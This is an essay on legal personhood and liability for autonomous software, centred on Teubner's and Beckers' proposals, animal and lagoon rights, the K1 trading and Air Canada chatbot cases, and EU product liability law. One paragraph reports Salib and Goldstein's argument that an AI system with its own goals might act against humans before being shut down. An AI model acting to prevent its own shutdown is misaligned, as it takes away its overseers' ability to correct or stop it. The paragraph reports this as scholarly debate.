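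She was responding to Teubner's later proposals on software, but the 2006 article already contains most of an answer. Teubner's example there is the social movement, which communicates, describes itself and acts in politics but has no legal personality. He could not use this example if he thought communication was enough for legal personality.

But this answer shows only that Teubner need not make the inference. He still has to explain which criteria law should apply and why software meets them, and he does little of this in the 2006 article. In places he writes as though the step were easy. After listing developments such as constitutional protection for nature and standing for environmental associations, he says that trees "do have standing". Most of the developments he lists give rights to human associations or duties to human beings, so Auer's objection is fair when applied to that passage.

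### Protecting animals, and protecting society from software

Lawyers use the same formal devices for animals and software, including legal personality, rights, duties and a place in court proceedings, but Teubner argues that the purposes are opposite. Animal rights are "basically defensive institutions" that bring animals into human society to protect them from it. Electronic agents become new centres of action in the economy, and society needs protection from them. He mentions trading programs whose automatic reactions threatened to cause another stock market crash.

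If the contrast is right, a legislator should draft legal status differently for animals and software agents. An animal needs enforceable protection and someone to speak for it, but it hardly needs the power to make contracts. A software agent needs very little protection, and its status would consist mainly of limited powers, with duties or safeguards for others.

Spain's law on the Mar Menor, a saltwater lagoon on the south-east coast, closely fits the defensive half. After pollution led to mass deaths of fish there, Law 19/2022 gave the lagoon and its basin legal personality and rights to protection and restoration. Anyone may go to court in its name, and committees that include residents and scientists look after its interests. The Constitutional Court upheld the law in November 2024. The lagoon has not become a trading partner, and it takes part in law only through the people who speak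 for it, much as Teubner's hybrids do.

Courts have been less willing to grant personhood to individual animals. In 2022 the New York Court of Appeals refused, by five votes to two, to apply habeas corpus, the procedure for challenging unlawful detention, to Happy, an elephant in the Bronx Zoo. The majority held that habeas corpus protects human beings. The Colorado Supreme Court unanimously reached the same result for five zoo elephants in January 2025. But in a 2022 case about a woolly monkey called Estrellita, Ecuador's Constitutional Court held that individual animals have rights under the constitution's provisions on nature. The outcome seems to depend heavily on the legal route, since claims based on rights of nature have fared better than claims that an animal is a person protected by habeas corpus. Teubner's theory allows for this sort of variation within law.

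Some American legislators reject Teubner's contrast. Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024 passed laws that exclude artificial intelligence, animals and parts of the natural environment from legal personhood in the same provision. All three states have also enacted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, so a program in Utah can form a binding contract for a company even though no authority there is allowed to recognise it as a person. These laws are consistent with each other, and they show how much commerce software can conduct without legal personhood.

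### Recent arguments about AI personhood

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), by Joel Leibo and colleagues, is the closest recent counterpart to Teubner's approach. It treats personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities, which societies can confer separately to solve particular problems without first deciding whether an AI system is conscious. One of its examples is a status that would give people who contract with an AI system an identifiable target for sanctions.

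In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, first circulated in 2024, Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein go further, arguing that a capable AI system with its own goals and no rights would have reason to act against humans before they switched it off. If it could make contracts, own property and sue for harm, it would have more to gain from peaceful trade. This complicates Teubner's contrast, because here rights for software are meant to protect society. The argument depends on the AI system having stable goals and trusting the courts to enforce its rights, and both may be hard to secure.

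Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, argued in August 2025 that companies should not build systems that seem conscious, because users would come to believe the systems have inner lives and campaign for their rights. He worries that personifying AI in everyday conversation will lead to personifying it in law. Teubner's separation of fields implies that this need not happen, but the history of companies gives Suleyman some support. If some AI systems did turn out to be capable of suffering, they would have a claim to defensive status too, and the contrast with animals would then be between two purposes that the same entity's status might have to serve.

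In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that the law could avoid personhood by imposing duties on AI agents without giving them rights. That would suit Teubner's view of software as something society needs protection from. But a duty to pay compensation means little for a program that owns nothing. Granting a program legal personality also carries a risk, which the Law Commission of England and Wales noted in a July 2025 paper: it might shield developers from claims they would otherwise have to meet.

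## Deciding who pays when autonomous software does harm

A program that orders too many chains costs its own user money. Deciding who should pay is harder when a program harms someone else even though every human involved was careful. The victim may have no claim against anyone, because claims for compensation usually depend on showing that a person broke a duty. Teubner calls this a responsibility gap, and by 2018 it had become his main argument for giving software a legal status.

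In *Digital Personhood?*, the English summary of his 2018 article, Teubner distinguishes three risks. The autonomy risk arises when a program makes its own decisions. The association risk arises when people and programs work so closely together that nobody can separate their contributions. These two risks correspond to the actants and hybrids in his 2006 paper. He added a third, the network risk, which arises when many programs interact.

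Teubner and Beckers turned this scheme into liability rules in their 2021 book, *Three Liability Regimes for Artificial Intelligence*. *Responsibility for Algorithmic Misconduct* (Beckers and Teubner, 2023) restated the rules and applied them to three cases. Beckers and Teubner match each risk to a type of machine behaviour that computer scientists had already described, but they argue that liability also depends on what people have come to expect of software in a given setting, such as whether they treat it as a tool or as an assistant.

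### Software as a contracting agent

Under the 2018 proposal, the bicycle company's ordering program would make declarations as the company's agent, and would need only the legal capacity to represent someone else. Most German lawyers instead treat such declarations as the company's own, even if the program chose the supplier and the price. Teubner calls this an untenable fiction. Some of these lawyers argue that any legal status for software would violate human dignity. Teubner replies that they should then forbid people to delegate such decisions to software, rather than allow it and pretend that no delegation took place.

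A program is presumably not aware of making a declaration, but Teubner points out that German courts no longer require such awareness even of humans. The Bundesgerichtshof asks whether others may understand the conduct as a binding declaration, and whether the person could have recognised this with due care. Teubner thinks programmers can write knowledge of such social norms into software.

Auer considers this circular. The rules on agency apply when an agent makes a declaration of its own, so lawyers cannot extend them to software by analogy and then use the analogy to supply the missing declaration. She also doubts that there is a social norm of treating a program's output as the program's own declaration. Whether such a norm exists is partly an empirical question, and neither of them offers evidence about what people in business assume.

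Auer adds that the rules would serve no purpose. In German law, a human agent who makes a contract without authority can be personally liable to the other party, which gives agents a reason to follow their instructions. Liability cannot deter a program, and she thinks its makers could simply program it not to exceed its authority. She is right about deterrence, but if programmers cannot predict what a learning system will do, they cannot reliably prevent it from making unauthorised contracts.

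### When the user pays

Teubner's argument about contract performance is better. Suppose the bicycle company promises fifty bicycles to a hire firm by 1 May, and a dispatcher sends them to another customer. Section 278 of the German Civil Code makes the company liable for the dispatcher's breach. If a scheduling program makes the same decision, the company can escape liability by proving that it broke no duty itself. Teubner argues that equal treatment requires the same result in both cases. Otherwise, companies could reduce their liability by replacing staff with software.

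Beckers and Teubner apply vicarious liability, which is liability for another's wrongful act, to harm outside contracts as well. A court would check five conditions:

1. A person or organisation delegated a task to the program.
2. The task required the program to make autonomous decisions.
3. The program acted wrongfully in a way that no programmer could foresee or explain.
4. Its action broke a duty of care under a contract or under tort law, the law of civil wrongs.
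5. The action caused the damage.

If all five hold, the user alone pays as the principal, although the manufacturer may still be liable for a defective product. The victim can recover for financial losses as well as for injury and property damage.

Many lawyers would prefer strict liability, under which someone who uses a dangerous thing pays for the harm it causes even if the use was lawful. Teubner objects that such rules are designed for things that malfunction, whereas the danger of autonomous software is that it makes bad decisions. Strict liability also usually excludes purely financial loss. But his comparison with human helpers is imperfect too, because in German tort law an employer can in principle escape liability for an employee by proving careful selection and supervision. Beckers and Teubner's conditions include no such defence, so a user of software could be liable where an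 employer would not be.

Their test case concerns K1, a supercomputer that predicted investors' mood from news and social media. Samathur Li Kin-kan, a Hong Kong investor, let Raffaele Costa's firm Tyndaris use it to trade $2.5 billion, most of it borrowed. On 14 February 2018, according to Insurance Journal's *Going to Court Over Losses When Robot Is to Blame* (2019), K1 ordered $1.5 billion of futures on the S&P 500 share index, and the index fell after inflation figures came out higher than expected. The fall triggered a stop-loss set at 1.4 per cent, the level at which the broker sells to limit the damage. Li's fund lost $20.5 million, and the index recovered within hours.

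Beckers and Teubner treat the stop-loss order as an unlawful decision by the algorithm, for which Costa would be liable as principal. This assumes that the algorithm chose the stop-loss and that the choice breached a duty. Li claimed to have been told that K1 would set the stop-loss each day, while Costa claimed to have told him that humans would. The founder of the company that developed K1 said it was designed only to produce signals about sentiment. If a human chose the 1.4 per cent threshold, the program made no autonomous decision. A losing trade also does not prove a breach of duty. Li's lawyers called the threshold crude, but a court would still have had to decide whether a competent manager could have used it.

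The lawsuit was largely about what human beings had said, not about a responsibility gap. Simmons & Simmons' *AI-powered investments* (2019), a law firm's account based on the pleadings, explains that Tyndaris sued first, for about $3 million in unpaid fees. Li's investment company then counterclaimed for about $23 million in losses, alleging that Tyndaris had misrepresented what K1 could do. According to another law firm's overview, Collyer Bristow's *How has AI impacted litigation?* (2025), the parties settled in May 2020, and no court ruled on these questions.

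A Canadian tribunal did decide a smaller case, *Moffatt v Air Canada*, in 2024. The airline's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could apply for a bereavement discount after travelling. Collyer Bristow reports that the tribunal found it remarkable that the airline suggested the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal treated the chatbot as part of the website and ordered the airline to pay the difference in fare. So a user can be liable for its software's statements even if the software has no legal status. But the tribunal found the airline negligent, so its reasoning would not help a customer whose airline had taken every reasonable precaution.

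Some critics think it unfair to make the user pay alone, since manufacturers and the firms that supply updates also influence what the software does. Beckers and Teubner answer that the user has accepted the risk of delegating. Their answer is convincing for an investment firm that profits from delegation, but less so for a consumer whose personal assistant program causes harm that only its manufacturer could have prevented.

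### When members of a network share the loss

Beckers and Teubner propose enterprise liability for cases where the conditions of vicarious liability fail because nobody can isolate the program's decision. The conditions are as follows:

1. Humans and machines cooperated.
2. An unlawful decision resulted.
3. Their activities were densely intertwined.
4. Nobody can attribute the decision to either the humans or the algorithm.
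5. Nobody can establish a causal link between any individual action and the damage.
6. The victim can prove that the collective decision caused the damage.

The members of the network are then liable, including producers, programmers, traders and the people who worked with the software. The victim would normally sue the producer, who could recover part of the money from the others. Each member's share depends on how much it benefits from the network and how much control it has. In a 2023 review of the book, the legal scholar Tomàs Gabriel García-Micó places this scheme between liability for organisations and American market-share liability. American courts developed market-share liability in the 1980s for victims of the drug diethylstilbestrol, who often could not tell which company had made the pills that harmed them.

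In the Panama Papers investigation, an international group of journalists used software to sort a huge leak of documents about offshore companies. Beckers and Teubner imagine that the investigation led to a false accusation against an innocent person, even though the software selected documents as intended and the journalists checked them diligently. A court would attribute the accusation to the journalists and the software together, and the victim could sue either the news organisation that controlled the work or the software's producer.

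This example shows how the rule would work better than it shows why the rule is needed. People still decided to publish, and in England a newspaper can be liable for a false accusation without proof of carelessness, though it has a defence if it reasonably believed that publication was in the public interest. The gap in liability is easier to see when a doctor and a diagnostic program together reach a harmful diagnosis and neither contribution was faulty by itself.

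Beckers and Teubner do not give a formula for the shares. In an invented example, a victim wins €600,000, the network has three members, and the court gives benefit and control equal weight.

| Member | Benefit | Control | Network share | Final payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software producer | 30% | 50% | 40% | €240,000 |
| News organisation | 60% | 40% | 50% | €300,000 |
| Software distributor | 10% | 10% | 10% | €60,000 |

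The producer pays the victim €600,000 and recovers €360,000 from the other two. If the court gave control three times as much weight as benefit, the producer and the news organisation would each bear €270,000. In that case, if the news organisation went bankrupt and could pay nothing, the producer would lose €540,000. Members would therefore have good reason to agree on their shares in advance.

Victims may not know which company is at the centre of a network. Ochs (2025), a sociologist's review of the book's revised German edition, reports a simpler procedure in which the victim can turn to any member as a "one stop shop". That member pays first, then claims the appropriate shares from the others.

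### When an industry fund pays

If many programs interact without human involvement, there may be no principal or association to sue. Beckers and Teubner would then compensate victims from a fund run by a regulator, which would also decide on compensation. A claimant would have to show that interconnected algorithmic decisions amounted to a breach of duty and together caused the damage. Companies in the industry would contribute in advance according to their market share, and after an accident the regulator could demand more from those best able to solve the problem. It could also order them to slow down or shut off dangerous systems. The model is the American Superfund, which pays for cleaning up hazardous waste.

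The example is the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. US prosecutors later charged the trader Navinder Sarao with spoofing, or placing orders to mislead others without intending to carry them out. Beckers and Teubner accept that spoofing triggered the crash, but they blame most of the damage on similarly programmed trading algorithms that reinforced each other's actions. A small fee for access to the market would finance the fund.

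The 2010 flash crash does not fit Beckers and Teubner's conditions for compensation very well. They would compensate investors only if the algorithms had broken trading rules, because ordinary volatility should not give anyone a claim. Yet they introduce the crash as a case in which each algorithm may act correctly, and the clearest breach was by a human trader, Sarao. They also say in a footnote that human involvement would bring a case under vicarious or enterprise liability instead. A fund of this kind would need rules about how trading programs may interact, so that a court could identify what the algorithms had done wrong together.

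García-Micó welcomes the three regimes as a good balance between compensation, innovation and prevention. He notes that a worldwide fund would need international cooperation that is hard to reach, so the book proposes a European one that other countries might copy. The classification can be uncertain. His review gives Google's autocomplete function as an example of interconnected algorithms, while the 2023 article treats it as a digital assistant. The classification would decide whether Google or an industry fund paid, so the parties would probably dispute it first.

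### How much personhood the rules require

In 2018 Teubner thought all three solutions required limited legal personhood, whether for the program, the human-machine association or the risk pool. The 2023 article grants it only to programs that act as assistants. They need it because, in the authors' view, a principal can be vicariously liable only for an agent with the legal capacity to break a duty. The article treats a program in a hybrid as only a member of the network and an interconnected algorithm as only part of a risk pool.

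This change did not run steadily in one direction. García-Micó reads the 2021 book as giving limited capacity to the network of humans and machines. In 2023 Beckers and Teubner mentioned rights and duties for the hybrid itself as a future possibility, but preferred to hold its members liable. In the revised German edition, *Digitale Aktanten, Hybride, Schwärme* (2024), they propose making hybrids full legal subjects in future and relying on network liability under existing law. They seem to have abandoned one part of the 2018 position, personhood for risk pools. Teubner had already conceded in 2019 that there is no longer anything definite to personify when programs are interconnected.

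In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the Commission consider making sophisticated robots "e-persons", with full legal personality and an obligation to pay for their own mistakes. Beckers and Teubner think this status would make sense only for programs that pursue their own interests, whereas today's programs mostly work for someone else. It also would not help in a hybrid, where nobody can identify an individual culprit, or in a large network, where the victim would have to find the responsible e-person among many.

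They also reject separate rules for each kind of machine. They ask why road accident victims should benefit from strict liability while hospital patients remain unprotected from algorithmic errors, and they suspect that lobbying would decide which industries faced weaker liability rules.

### Accidents without compensation

Auer doubts that a responsibility gap is a problem, because compensation is the exception in private law. She thinks that in most accidents nobody has breached a duty and the victims bear the loss, partly because wider liability would discourage useful activity. On this view, the fact that nobody pays for harm done by software is no reason to make somebody pay.

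She is right that Teubner needs a further reason. Equal treatment is one, because the hire firm would have received compensation for the dispatcher's mistake and is asking for no more than it had before. Ochs reports another from the German edition, that people immune from liability will engage in too much of the harmful activity.

Auer also rejects the comparison with human helpers. A principal who has paid for a helper's mistake can threaten to recover the money from the helper, but such a threat has no effect on a program. This is a strong objection to e-persons but a weaker one to vicarious liability, because the user pays and can respond by testing the program more thoroughly, limiting its tasks or buying insurance.

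Her own solution is to develop the duties of care that people already owe when they program and use software. She expects courts to apply more objective standards and to place the burden of proof on whoever was in a position to control the risk. In many cases the result would be the same as under Teubner's rule. The two approaches differ when the user proves it took all the care the law required, because Teubner would still make the user pay.

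### European Union law

The European Union has not adopted any of the three regimes, but it has revised its rules on product liability. Directive 2024/2853 expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, so the manufacturer of defective software is liable without proof of fault. Member states must apply the directive to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

The Directive makes some of the cases that concern Teubner easier for victims to win. A court judging whether a product is defective must consider the effect of the product's ability to keep learning, so a manufacturer cannot escape liability simply because the software learned the harmful behaviour after it was sold. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely. If several businesses are liable for the same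 damage, the victim can recover full compensation from any one of them, much as in Beckers and Teubner's network.

But only human beings can claim under the Directive, and only for death, injury, damaged property, and lost or corrupted data. It does not cover property used exclusively for professional purposes, data used professionally, purely financial loss, or damage to reputation. So it would not have helped Li's investment company, the falsely accused person in the Panama Papers example, or investors in the flash crash.

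Some gaps remain even for physical injury, because a bad decision does not prove that a product is defective. A diagnostic program may outperform most doctors and still miss an obvious tumour in one patient. A court might find that the program as a whole was as safe as people were entitled to expect. Under vicarious liability, the court would instead ask whether that particular diagnosis fell below the required standard.

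The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025, so national law still governs fault-based claims. The directive would have helped people making these claims, including for kinds of damage that product liability does not cover. Courts could have ordered the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and presumed a causal link between a defendant's fault and a system's output. But the claims would still have depended on somebody's fault, so the directive would not have closed the gap that Teubner describes.

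The product liability Directive contains something close to an industry fund. If victims cannot recover damages because no business is liable, or because those liable are insolvent, member states may use existing compensation schemes or set up new ones, preferably without public money. The provision is optional and covers only damage from defective products, so it would not cover harm caused by a group of trading programs that each worked as designed.
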